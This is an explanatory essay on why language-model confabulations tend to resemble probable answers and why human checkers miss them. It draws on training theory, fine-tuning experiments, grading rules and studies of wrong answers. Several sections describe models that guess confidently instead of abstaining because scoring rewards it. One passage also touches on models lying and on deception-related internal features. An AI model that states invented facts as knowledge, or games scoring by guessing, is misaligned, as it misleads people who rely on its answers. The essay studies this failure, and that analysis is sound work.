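# Why AI confabulations resemble likely answers, and what that does to human error detection

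## What counts as a confabulation, a prior and a random error

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Software then picks one token, adds it to the passage and repeats the step. It may pick the most probable token each time, which is called greedy decoding, or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude answer factual questions this way. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. A model therefore assigns a probability to "Chicago" as the answer to a question, and to any other town.

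The probabilities come from training, which has two main stages. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token across a very large body of text. After a prediction, an automatic procedure slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that really came next more probable. This produces a base model, which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) treats as an approximation to the distribution of its training text. Post-training, which includes fine-tuning on chosen examples, turns the base model into an assistant. Developers supply sample answers or score the model's own attempts, and further adjustments make the preferred kind of answer more probable. Reducing false statements is often one of the aims.

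Neither stage gives the model a table of facts. If the training text repeated a fact often, the right answer usually ends up with a high probability, but the model still produces some continuation when the fact was rare or missing, because the probabilities always add up to one. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

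### Confabulation and its neighbours

A confabulation, or fabrication, is a specific false statement that a model produces in place of knowledge it lacks or fails to retrieve. An exact date is specific enough to qualify, while "sometime in autumn" commits the model to much less, and "I don't know" is an abstention. Several other kinds of false output look similar but have different causes.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, with the intent that someone accept it as true. To find out what a model believes, they ask it about the matter several times without pressure and check that the answers agree. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief. By that measure, a model that gives three different birthdays in three attempts has no belief about the date, so none of its answers is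 a lie.

Repeated falsehoods come from the training text. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) calls them imitative falsehoods. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answered that you get seven years of bad luck. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues, 2026) describes such a model as "simply misinformed" and does not count the error as a confabulation. Many people have written that broken mirrors bring bad luck, but a model can confabulate that a particular player came from Chicago even if nobody has written it, using only a general pattern in the text about where players come from. The two kinds of error are easy to confuse because the confabulated birthplace is also, in a sense, probable given the training text.

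In a reasoning slip, the model has what it needs to work out the answer but gets it wrong. Lin and colleagues cite GPT-3 giving 14,812 as the product of 1,241 and 123; the correct figure is 152,643. Misreading a supplied document is a different kind of error. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) separates factuality errors, which conflict with the world, from faithfulness errors, which conflict with the instructions or text given to the model. One of its examples is a model that summarises the wrong portion of a text. A person can check that summary against the original, but has no such text to hand when checking a confabulated birthplace.

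A single wrong answer does not show which kind of error it is, so Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, repeat the question with different wording and settings. If any version produces the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion". They reserve "confabulation" for confident errors that persist through every rephrasing. The definition above is broader and covers both failures of retrieval and missing facts. Other researchers use "confabulation" only for wrong answers that vary between samples.

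### From the neurological ward to the chatbot

The review *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation* traces the term "confabulation" to Korsakoff's descriptions of amnesic patients. In 1901 Bonhoeffer separated spontaneous, dream-like confabulations from a "confabulation of embarrassment", which patients use to cover a gap in memory. Kopelman later introduced the terms used today, "spontaneous" and "provoked" confabulation. A provoked confabulation is a response to questioning, and a chatbot's false answer resembles this kind.

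*Stranger than Fiction* illustrates confabulation with Henry, a patient who has memory impairments after frontal brain damage. Henry correctly reports that he is married with four children, but says he has been married for four months when it has been thirty years. Asked how he could have four children after four months, he says they are adopted, which they are not. His answers are hypotheses that fit what he still knows, and he doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

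Most clinical confabulations are unremarkable. According to *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* (Dalla Barba and La Corte, 2015), they are mostly habits and repeated events that the patient mistakes for a particular episode. In the studies it cites, less than 5% of confabulations were bizarre or fantastic. While waiting for his own brain scan, a patient known as MG told a radiologist that he had come to the hospital that day to accompany a friend. The radiologist suspected nothing, although the friend did not exist.

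The comparison has limits. Patients confabulate mainly about their own lives, although Michael Kopelman, in *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome* (2023), recalls a woman who also confabulated about general knowledge. According to de Boer and colleagues, the resemblance is in observable behaviour, the filling of gaps with coherent material, and the underlying mechanisms differ fundamentally.

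Most people, including researchers, say "hallucination" rather than "confabulation". The standard objection is that a hallucination is a sensory experience without an outside stimulus, and a language model has no sensory experience. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) make this objection in *Hallucination or Confabulation?* and prefer "confabulation", though they concede that fewer people understand it. Vannacci (2026) likewise objects in *Borrowing Carefully* that "hallucination" places the error in perception. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted "confabulation" in its 2024 risk profile for generative AI, but also applied it to output that departs from the prompt or contradicts the model's earlier statements. Researchers still use "hallucination" loosely. Kim and colleagues examined 91 papers with the word in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a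 confident or plausible error.

The psychiatrist and essayist Scott Alexander proposes a third word, "guess", in *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* (2026). A pupil who does not know an exam answer can guess without penalty. By his rough estimate, "Thomas Edison" has a one in ten chance of being the right answer to a "who invented" question in American history, and even "John Smith" is more likely to earn a mark than a blank space. People mostly refrain out of embarrassment. On Alexander's account, training rewards a model for right guesses and does not punish wrong ones, so the model guesses. He thinks "hallucination" makes an ordinary strategy look like madness and encourages readers to conclude that the model does nothing resembling thought.

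"Guess" describes the process well but works less well as a name for the error, since some guesses are right and a confabulation is false by definition. Alexander also makes a stronger claim, that the model knows how slim its chances are. He cites findings that features related to deception become active inside models as they hallucinate, and says he nearly called the essay "Lies, Not Hallucinations". Friends talked him out of it, arguing that the model has no better answer to hide. The evidence from such features needs care, because *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) finds that detectors of this sort often track concepts that happen to accompany lying. In *Humans versus Machines*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus takes nearly the opposite view to Alexander's, that models cannot tell truth from falsehood and that their true and false statements come from one statistical process.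 An answer can be called a confabulation without resolving this disagreement.

### Chicago or a village

Suppose someone asks a model for the birthplace of an obscure American basketball player, and the model lacks the fact. (*Popular but Wrong* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions of this form, drawing on a set of 13,309 players.) The model may still have plenty of information about where such players tend to come from. A prior is the set of probabilities that a person or model would assign to the possible answers knowing only what kind of question it is. To use invented numbers, a model might assign 5% to Chicago, 0.1% to a mid-sized city, and almost nothing to a particular village in Nebraska.

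If the player comes from somewhere else, "Chicago" is a likely error, meaning a wrong answer that is probable under the prior compared with the alternatives. An answer with a probability of 5% is still wrong 19 times in 20.

A random error is a wrong answer drawn evenly from all answers of the right type, whatever their probability. If the list has 20,000 towns and villages, each wrong one has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of being drawn. Most places are small, so the draw will nearly always produce somewhere like the Nebraska village, and it will never produce "Tuesday", which is not a place. "Random" describes how the answer was picked, so a random draw could still produce a likely answer such as Chicago, but very rarely. A model that samples from the invented prior outputs "Chicago" once in twenty answers, and under greedy decoding it does so every time if Chicago heads the list.

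Any claim about a prior must specify whose prior it is. The model has one, and so does the checker, the person who judges whether the output is correct. Checkers also differ from each other, so a Chicago sports reporter and a reader in Lisbon will not rate the same towns as probable. A prior also depends on how the question is described, because the description determines what kind of question it is. If the description includes a player's Lithuanian surname, Kaunas may become a more probable answer than Chicago.

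### What "plausible" can mean

Almost everyone who writes about these errors calls them "plausible", but the word has several meanings. Kalai and colleagues use it for anything that is not nonsense, which makes the village as plausible as Chicago. Kim and colleagues found that some authors use it to mean fluent and others to mean confident. They chose "confident" because current models are nearly always fluent. Explaining what people fail to notice requires separating three meanings.

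An answer can be probable given the question, which is what the prior measures. Chicago is a more probable birthplace than the village. An answer can also be fluent, meaning well formed and in the expected style, including a confident tone. Fluency is independent of probability, since "He was born in" reads equally well before either place name. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) gives an example from people who answered questions without knowing the answers. One invented a flat 15% tax on withdrawals from a Roth IRA, an American retirement account, using the vocabulary of financial regulation throughout.

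An answer can also be consistent with what the checker believes, which varies between checkers. Someone who remembers reading that the player grew up in rural Texas will doubt "Chicago", however common it is among players in general. Dalla Barba and La Corte describe a 67-year-old patient, CA, who tells the doctor that her illness began with a sore throat, that she could not go to school, and that her mother called the doctor. Nothing in the account sounds wrong to someone who does not know her age.

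An experiment that varies one of these properties can easily vary another, and people checking answers also confuse them. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), a three-round study of people rating chatbot answers, reports that raters often conflated correctness with relevance and consistency, and relied more on surface cues as the tasks grew denser.

### The argument in four steps

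The claim that confabulations are hard to catch because they resemble likely answers rests on a short chain of reasoning. It uses one measure, the catch rate, which is the share of wrong answers that a checker flags as wrong. (The measure needs a companion, the false alarm rate, or share of correct answers flagged as wrong, because a checker who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate.)

1. A model without the fact answers from its prior. For the obscure player, it names a city that many players come from.
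2. That prior resembles the checker's. The model learned from text that people wrote, and the checker has picked up many of the same regularities from reading and from life, so both rate Chicago far above the village.
3. Checkers notice errors by their clash with expectation. "Chicago" passes without a second thought, while the name of a tiny village makes the reader stop and perhaps look it up.
4. So checkers catch likely errors less often than random ones.

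The conclusion is that checkers catch a smaller share of likely errors than of random ones. It would hold whether they caught 10% and 20% respectively or 80% and 95%. It applies to checkers who do not already know the answer and do not look up every claim, because anyone who knows the true birthplace will reject both Chicago and the village. The first two steps concern models and what they share with people, and the third concerns human attention, so evidence for one step does little to support the others.

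The argument also requires a prior under which some answers are much more probable than others. Birthplaces have such a prior, since some cities produce many players and most villages produce none. But every day of the year is about equally probable as a birthday, so a confabulated birthday is no more probable than one drawn at random, and the argument gives no reason to expect people to miss it more often.

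## Why training leads models to guess

The first step of the argument is that a model that doesn't know a fact answers from its prior. This step would fail if the model abstained or gave an answer that is improbable under its prior. The theory deals much more with how often a model errs than with which wrong answer it gives.

### Facts that appear only once

The earliest of these results depends on calibration, which is how closely a predictor's confidence matches how often it is right. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when she gave a 30% chance of rain. Calibration is a weak requirement, since a forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning also meets it.

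In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) extended the idea to statements. If statements are grouped by how likely the model is to produce them, the model is calibrated when each group makes up the same share of its output as of the source of its training text. They proved that such a model must produce falsehoods at a certain minimum rate, even if every sentence in its training text was true.

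The proof covers arbitrary facts, which no one could work out from a rule or pattern. The paper's example is a sentence about who ate a tuna sandwich, where, on which day and why. No one could derive that sentence without having read it. The fact that 572 is smaller than 120,523 is not arbitrary in this sense, because anyone who has learned how numbers work can tell without having seen the two compared.

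The share of the source that the training text missed is about equal to the share of statements in the text that appear exactly once. The statistician I. J. Good published this estimate in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. If we remove one statement from the text at random, the chance that the rest of the text does not contain it is exactly the share of statements that appear once. The next statement from the source is about as likely to be missing from the text.

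Suppose the training text contains 10,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 2,000 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. By Good's estimate, about 20% of further birthday statements from the same source would be about someone new. A calibrated model therefore states birthdays it has not seen about 20% of the time. For each new person, only one of 365 possible dates is right, and nothing in the text favours any of them. About 364 in 365 of these statements are false, so the model is wrong on close to 20% of all the birthdays it states.

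In general form, with probability of at least 99% over the choice of training text, the bound is:

hallucination rate ≥ once-seen share − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts ÷ number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training statements, so the last term is negligible for a large body of text. The ratio of facts to falsehoods is tiny for lunches, because there are vastly more false stories than true ones. For birthdays it is 1 to 364, and multiplying by 300 gives about 82 percentage points, which more than cancels a bound of 20%. The informal reasoning about birthdays still holds, but only a later theorem gave a usable guarantee for them.

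Kalai and Vempala note that their result does not explain why models invent references to articles, since most articles appear in many lists and catalogues. Fabricated references need another explanation, such as a model being too small to store every title. The result also does not make falsehoods inevitable in a finished product. Post-training can reduce them, though it makes the model somewhat less calibrated.

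In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship on models small enough to control completely. They took facts about films from the IMDb database, each a list of actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year, and trained bigram models, which predict each entry only from the one before it. Such a model can combine true pairs into a false statement. Each model trained on 10,000 statements and then generated another 10,000. Miao and Kearns varied how often facts repeated, which moved the once-seen share from 0% to 100%. The share of false statements rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%. A slope of one half is compatible with the bound because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which rose along with the once-seen share.

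They also made models miscalibrated on purpose by counting as little as 5% of the training examples twice. This shifted probability towards statements the models had already seen and cut false statements by up to 40%. In related experiments, they fine-tuned modern language models on short biographies. These models also made fewer false statements when fewer facts appeared only once in the training data.

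That result suggests that errors depend on how far a model strays from its training text, a relationship Das and Srivastava (2026) made precise in *Innovation*. They define innovation as the probability a model assigns to statements absent from its training data. If a model is calibrated and the missing share is sizeable, the model innovates, and innovation implies false statements with high probability. Conversely, if the training data are all true, a model that never goes beyond them never errs. Giving up calibration therefore helps only if the model also stops producing new statements. Under the basic assumptions, one correction in the original bound grew with the size of the training text, so the bound did not rule out that enough text would remove the errors. Das and Srivastava proved that more text alone cannot remove them while the model still innovates.

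### Producing an answer and judging one

The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues covers questions as well as free-running text, and allows "I don't know" as a valid answer. It compares the task of producing a valid statement with the task of classifying statements as valid or not. In the classification test set, half the items are valid statements from the training source and half are errors drawn evenly from all possible errors.

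Any language model can serve as such a classifier. Let |E| be the number of possible errors and |V| the number of valid statements. Call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and an error otherwise. Kalai and colleagues proved that

error rate in producing ≥ 2 × error rate in classifying − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ measures miscalibration at that one threshold. It is the difference between how much of the model's output lies above the threshold and how much of the training source does.

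The proof covers two kinds of mistake. The classifier can accept an error only if the model gave that error a probability above 1/|E|, so the share of errors it accepts cannot exceed the total probability the model gives to those accepted errors. The classifier can also reject a valid statement. The rejected statements make up some share of the training source, and a model with a small δ places about the same share of its own output below the threshold. Nearly all of that output must be errors, because valid statements are few and each one below the threshold has a tiny probability. Adding the two kinds of mistake gives the inequality. The factor of 2 appears because each half of the test set counts for only half of the classification error rate.

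For base models, δ should be small. If a model put too much total probability on the statements above the threshold, scaling their probabilities down by the same factor would improve its predictions, and a training run that had converged would already have made that correction.

The inequality guarantees errors wherever a model cannot tell true from false. A good model classifies spellings almost perfectly, so the right-hand side is near zero, and models rarely misspell. But if the training text never mentions a person's birthday, the model can classify answers about it no better than chance. If 20% of questions are like this and the model handles the rest perfectly, it misclassifies half of that 20%, or 10% of the test set, and must err on about 20% of its answers, as in the earlier example.

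A model can also fail to separate true from false because it is a poor model. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of", the next words should be "her mind", and if the sentence begins with "He", they should be "his mind". The trigram model's prediction depends only on "out of" in both cases, so it must be wrong at least half the time. Fixing this would take a better model rather than more data of the same sort.

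For arbitrary facts, the paper derives a bound with much smaller corrections than the 2023 bound. If 20 million of 100 million training examples give a birthday that appears only once, a perfectly calibrated model errs on at least 18.0% of questions drawn in the same proportions as the training text. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model errs on at most 20.1% of them. The share of examples with a once-seen birthday, here 20%, is therefore close to the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve.

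A model can avoid errors if it doesn't have to be calibrated. For example, a program that answered a fixed list of questions from stored answers, used a calculator for arithmetic and said "I don't know" to everything else would never confabulate.

### Which wrong answer comes out

These theorems establish that errors occur, but not which ones. The inequality between producing and classifying holds for any error-free training source, but it gives a lower bound only on the total error rate, however the errors are spread over the possible wrong answers. The bounds for arbitrary facts, in their basic form, also assume that no unseen answer is more probable than another. Das and Srivastava state the 2023 result's assumption that, given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. The 2025 bound assumes that the right answer to each question is drawn uniformly from the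 possible answers. Under these assumptions, Chicago is no better a guess than the village in Nebraska, and a model that always named Chicago would be wrong just as often as one that picked places at random.

*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) gives the most useful account of which wrong answers models give. Some fine-tuning examples concern things the base model already has information about, and it quickly learns to answer those. Others are unfamiliar, meaning they require knowledge the base model lacks. The model cannot learn a general way to answer these correctly, but it can still lower its loss, the penalty that training works to reduce, by learning what kind of answer such examples tend to have. Kang and colleagues call the result an intelligent "blind guess", the single distribution of answers that gives the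 lowest total loss over all the unfamiliar examples, regardless of the individual question. They hypothesize that the model falls back on this distribution when it is later asked an unfamiliar question.

In ordinary fine-tuning, the loss on an example is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave the supplied answer. The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies of the answers. For example, if 8% of the unfamiliar examples have "Chicago" as the answer, and the only choice is between Chicago and anywhere else, a model that gives Chicago 8% has an average loss of 0.28. A model that gives it 99% has an average loss of 4.24, because its loss is large whenever the answer is another city. The blind guess is therefore the mix of answers found among the unfamiliar examples, which is a prior in the sense used here. Pretraining uses the same kind of loss,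 so the same reasoning should apply, although Kang and colleagues experimented only with fine-tuning.

They tested the hypothesis on Llama 2 7B, a small open model released in 2023, using two sets of questions. One set was MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects with options A to D. The less probability the base model gave to the right option, the more unfamiliar they considered the question. They then fine-tuned two copies of the model. In the first copy's training examples, the right answers were spread evenly over the four letters, whether the questions were familiar or not. In the second copy's, only the familiar examples were spread evenly, while half of the unfamiliar ones had the answer B and half had C. Both copies favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first copy drifted towards giving each letter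 a quarter of the probability, while the second drifted towards giving half to B and half to C.

Kang and colleagues also trained copies of a model on TriviaQA, which asks for short written answers. They measured how unfamiliar a question was by counting the base model's errors over 12 attempts. One copy, trained only on true answers, gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. Another, trained to respond "I don't know" to unfamiliar examples, increasingly abstained instead. A third copy saw just as many "I don't know" labels, but they weren't linked to unfamiliar questions, and it abstained at about the same rate however familiar the question was. Training on a given number of "I don't know" labels was therefore not enough to teach the model when to abstain.

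The same pattern appeared in reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward outputs more probable. A right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. Abstaining lost 3 points in one version and scored 0 in the other. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected reward of 2p − 3(1 − p), or 5p − 3, so when abstaining scores 0, an answer is worth giving only if it is more than 60% likely to be right. A random guess among four options earns −1.75 on average, which is better than −3 but worse than 0. A model that maximizes its reward should therefore guess in the first version and abstain in the second. Kang and colleagues observed both behaviors on unfamiliar questions, for MMLU and for TriviaQA.

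Reward models, which score other models' answers during training, also made blind guesses. One reward model whose unfamiliar training examples were all correct answers tended to rate any unfamiliar answer as correct.

The MMLU experiment is strong evidence for the mechanism in step one, because the model fell back on a distribution that the experimenters had planted. But that distribution was over letters, and for TriviaQA the researchers sorted outputs into right, wrong and abstaining and did not examine which wrong answers appeared. A strictly blind guess also ignores the question, so it could as easily be a river as a city. To reach "Chicago", the model must at least recognise that the question asks for an American player's birthplace and have a separate blind guess for questions of that kind. This is a modest extension, since models clearly respond to the kind of question asked, but measurements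 of real wrong answers are needed to confirm it.

### The most probable answer and a drawn answer

Even if the model answers from its prior, it won't necessarily answer "Chicago". Suppose the prior for the obscure player gives Chicago 8%, Los Angeles 7%, New York 6% and 79 other cities 1% each. Suppose also that the prior is accurate, so 8% of such players do come from Chicago.

A model that always gives the most probable answer is right 8% of the time, and all its errors are "Chicago". If a model instead draws its answer from the prior, it is right only when the draw matches the truth. The chance that both are Chicago is 8% of 8%, and adding up the same calculation for all 82 cities gives about 2.3%. About four in five of this model's errors name one of the 79 rare cities, because those cities together hold 79% of the probability.

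The table also includes two other ways of answering. One picks from the 82 cities with equal probability, so its mistakes are random errors. The other, a halfway case, squares each probability, rescales the results to add up to 100%, and then draws a city. This favors the most likely cities more strongly without ruling out the rest.

| How the model answers | Right | Errors naming Chicago | Errors naming Los Angeles or New York | Errors naming a rare city |
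|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most probable answer | 8% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Draw from the sharpened prior | 5.0% | 27% | 37% | 36% |
| Draw from the prior | 2.3% | 8% | 12% | 80% |
| Pick evenly from the list | 1.2% | 1% | 2% | 97% |

Errors made by sampling lean towards likely answers, since "Chicago" appears among them more than six times as often as among random errors. But most of the errors a reader checks will still name rare cities. A model that lacks the fact will name a city many players come from if it gives its most probable answer, but with this prior, a model that samples usually won't. If the prior were steeper, with Chicago at 60%, the two models would differ much less.

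Greedy decoding only approximates the top row, because it picks one token at a time and several cities can share a first token. If three of the rare cities were New Orleans, New Haven and New Bedford, "New" would have 9% against Chicago's 8%, and the model would write "New York".

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, gather evidence that each successive stage of post-training, from fine-tuning on examples to training on people's preferences, reduces the variety of a model's output. When someone asks GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for a random number between 1 and 10, it may answer 7 more than 60% of the time. Llama-2-13B-chat put more than 60% of its probability on 5. Models can still state the right probabilities. When told that a coin comes up heads 70% of the time, a model repeats the figure correctly but then fails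 to produce heads at that rate.

Reinforcement learning is one reason for such narrowing. A model minimizes its loss in ordinary fine-tuning by matching the frequencies, but when it is rewarded for right answers, it gets the most reward by always giving the most probable one. In the invented example, if each right answer scores 1 point, a model that draws from the prior averages 2.3 points per hundred questions, and one that always says "Chicago" averages 8.

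However, a model with a narrow range of outputs can still produce unlikely answers. Another model in the same survey, Mistral-7B-Instruct, produced the name "Avery" 40 times more often than it occurs in the American population. Similarly, the number 7 is no more likely than any other number in a fair draw. Narrowing concentrates errors on the answers the model produces most often, and these match what a checker would expect only if the model's prior resembles the checker's.

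### What graders reward

Whether a model guesses or abstains depends heavily on how developers score answers. Most tests award 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". Under that rule, even a guess with an 8% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under such scoring, whatever the test-taker believes about the right answer. They examined ten widely used tests and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, uses another model to grade answers on a scale of 1 to 10, and under its instructions an honest "I don't know" may score below a fair answer containing falsehoods. Developers who select models by such scores will favour those that guess.

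They propose stating a confidence target t in the question itself. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a correct answer earns 1 point, a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points and abstaining earns none. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. The reward scheme in which Kang and colleagues gave zero points for abstaining follows this rule with a target of 60%, since losing 3 points for a mistake and gaining 2 for a correct answer is the same ratio as losing 1.5 and gaining 1.

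Stating the target matters because no single policy is best for every penalty. It also avoids a problem that Hu and colleagues describe. Training a model to admit ignorance risks making it withhold facts it knows, while training it only on correct answers forces it to guess. They add that reinforcement learning with simple right-or-wrong rewards worsens calibration. This is consistent with results from GPT-4, whose probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy well in the base model but less well after reinforcement learning.

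Current models differ widely in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Of the questions a model does not answer correctly, the firm's "hallucination rate" is the share that the model answers wrongly instead of abstaining. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published in October, puts the rate at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates of 59% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

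The rate can change fast within one company's models. In September Artificial Analysis (2026) had reported a fall from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. Since a newer model then scored higher again, there is no steady trend towards abstention. (The firm revised its questions in October, so the September figures are not strictly comparable with the later ones.)

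Scoring rules have also begun to penalize wrong guesses. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives accuracy on these questions a 10% weight in its overall ranking of models and avoiding wrong guesses a 5% weight. The smaller weight is still enough to make blind guessing lower a model's score. If the second component is 100% minus the hallucination rate, a model that knows the answers to 60 questions in 100 and guesses on the other 40 with an 8% chance of success would gain about 0.3 points overall through accuracy and lose 5 through the hallucination rate.

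Artificial Analysis also publishes a score for AA-Omniscience alone, which rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and counts abstentions as zero. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and scored 54, so it gave false answers to about 5 questions in 100. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48, which with its 50% rate implies about 65 right answers and 17 false ones per hundred. Opus therefore ranks above Carbon on right answers alone, but below it when wrong answers are penalised.

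## Whether wrong answers cluster around likely ones

Researchers can test step one by comparing a model's wrong answers with the right ones. Ni and colleagues, whose questions about basketball players supplied the Chicago example, did this with facts from Wikidata, a public database that accompanies Wikipedia. They asked for the directors of 10,964 films, the performers of 2,157 songs and the birthplaces of 13,309 players. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, and five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

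The researchers could not count how often each name appeared in the training text, so they used two substitutes. They measured the popularity of a person or city by its number of links to Wikipedia pages in different languages, and its association with the question by the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both, for example the player and the city. The models answered by greedy decoding, so the results describe only each model's top answer, not the spread of answers it might give.

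### Films, songs and basketball players

The first four rows of the table describe GPT-3.5, and the last gives the range across the five open models.

| | Films | Songs | Basketball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 94% | 72% | 35% |
| Median links of the right answer, where the model erred | 21 | 31.5 | 75 |
| Median links of the wrong answer | 5 | 39 | 186 |
| Distinct names among the wrong answers | 79% | 82% | 13% |
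| Wrong answers more popular than the truth (open models) | 48–64% | 44–60% | 69–79% |

The basketball errors fit step one best. GPT-3.5's median wrong city had more than twice as many links as the right one, and its 8,667 wrong answers named only about 1,150 different cities. Some repetition is expected, because some players share a birthplace. For two of the open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2-7B, the correct answers were better-known cities than the wrong ones. This is another sign of guessing, because a model that names a big city regardless of the player will be right mostly about players from big cities. Llama 3 8B named the right city for 13% of players, and those cities had a median of 191 links, compared with 149 for its wrong answers.

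Films are an exception to the pattern of models giving a wrong name that is more famous than the right one. GPT-3.5's median wrong director had 5 links, against 21 for the right one. GPT-3.5 is an extreme case, because it answered nearly all the film questions correctly and its errors come from the few difficult ones left. The median wrong director from the open models had between 15 and 31 links. Invented names may also lower these figures, because Ni and colleagues gave a popularity of zero to any name they could not find in Wikidata, at least in their calibration data.

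If a model drew its wrong answers from the same distribution as the right ones, the wrong answer would be the more popular of the two about half the time, so the shares in the last row can be compared with one half. Random errors would be more popular than the right answer far less often, because most cities and most directors are obscure. The basketball errors lean towards popular answers even more than the prior does, as expected with greedy decoding. The shares for film and song are near one half, which means those errors are about as popular as the right answers and more popular than random errors would be.

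Popularity is also only a rough measure of the prior. If a film has a Hindi title, an Indian director is a likely answer, even one with few links. The wrong directors varied widely, which suggests that the models' guesses depended heavily on the title. The film results are therefore stronger evidence against the idea that models simply name someone famous than against step one.

Some errors may come from association instead, as when a model names a film's producer in place of its director. For 20 to 40% of GPT-3.5's errors, the wrong answer appeared with the subject in more articles than the right answer did. For the open models, the figure was only 5 to 16% for films and songs.

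### Confidence in popular wrong answers

Ni and colleagues measured a model's confidence in an answer as the average probability of its tokens. Among wrong answers, confidence generally rose with popularity or association, so the models gave higher probability to more familiar errors. After allowing for the other measures, the correlation between confidence and the number of shared articles ranged across the six models from 0.14 to 0.66 for songs and from 0.18 to 0.50 for films, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

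In basketball, where the errors clustered most, the relationship disappeared. Ni and colleagues explain that nearly all the cities the models named are popular, and that few players share more than a handful of articles with any city. That leaves little variation in either measure for confidence to correlate with.

They then trained a small neural network to estimate the chance that an answer was right from its confidence and the popularity measures. Mean confidence on wrong answers fell from 0.765 to 0.254. A standard method that only rescales confidence to match past accuracy lowered it to 0.305, so most of the fall doesn't require information about popularity. Popularity helped more with separating right answers from wrong ones. A cut-off on confidence sorted 77% of answers correctly, with or without rescaling, and adding the popularity measures raised this to 84%. Most of that improvement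 came from the measure of association. For films, the median right answer shared between 9 and 24 articles with the film, depending on the model, while the median wrong answer shared at most two.

### When one part of a question outweighs another

Frequency can also distort an answer even when the training text contained the relevant fact. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that names Kim Jong Un when asked for a famous singer in North Korea. The paper calls this knowledge overshadowing. "North Korea" dominates the prediction, and "singer" has too little effect on it.

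They found that the rate of such errors rises in a straight line with the logarithm of relative popularity, which is the number of training statements behind the dominant answer for each statement behind the overshadowed one. In symbols,

R = α log(P/P₀)

where P is the relative popularity, and α and P₀ are constants that they fitted to the data. R is the rate at which the model gives the dominant answer where it is wrong, divided by the rate at which it gives that answer where it is right. Going from a ratio of 2:1 to 10:1 therefore adds as much to R as going from 10:1 to 50:1.

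The same kind of law holds for relative length, which is the length of the whole prompt divided by the length of the part that should change the answer. Zhang and colleagues count seven tokens in the singer prompt, and "singer" is one of them, so its relative length is 7. This kind of law also holds for model size, with larger models making more of these errors.

The researchers trained models from scratch on artificial token sequences so that they could control relative popularity exactly, at ratios between 2:1 and 100:1. They then found the same pattern after fine-tuning models of up to 13 billion parameters on made-up facts. This is good evidence that frequency alone can cause the errors, because nothing else differed between the training sets. It is weaker evidence of how often the errors occur in much larger models trained on ordinary text.

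An overshadowed answer is probable given part of the question. Few readers would accept Kim Jong Un as a singer, because they notice the word "singer", which barely affected the model's prediction. A person checking the answer can therefore easily spot some errors that were likely under the model's prior.

In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) look for a similar conflict in GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. They theorise that a model can give an answer favoured by frequent associations in its training text even when the prompt contains evidence against it. For example, a prompt describes a physicist who made major contributions to modern physics but did not formulate special relativity, and asks whether this is Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein. A model may still answer Einstein, because Einstein and relativity appear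 together so often in the training text.

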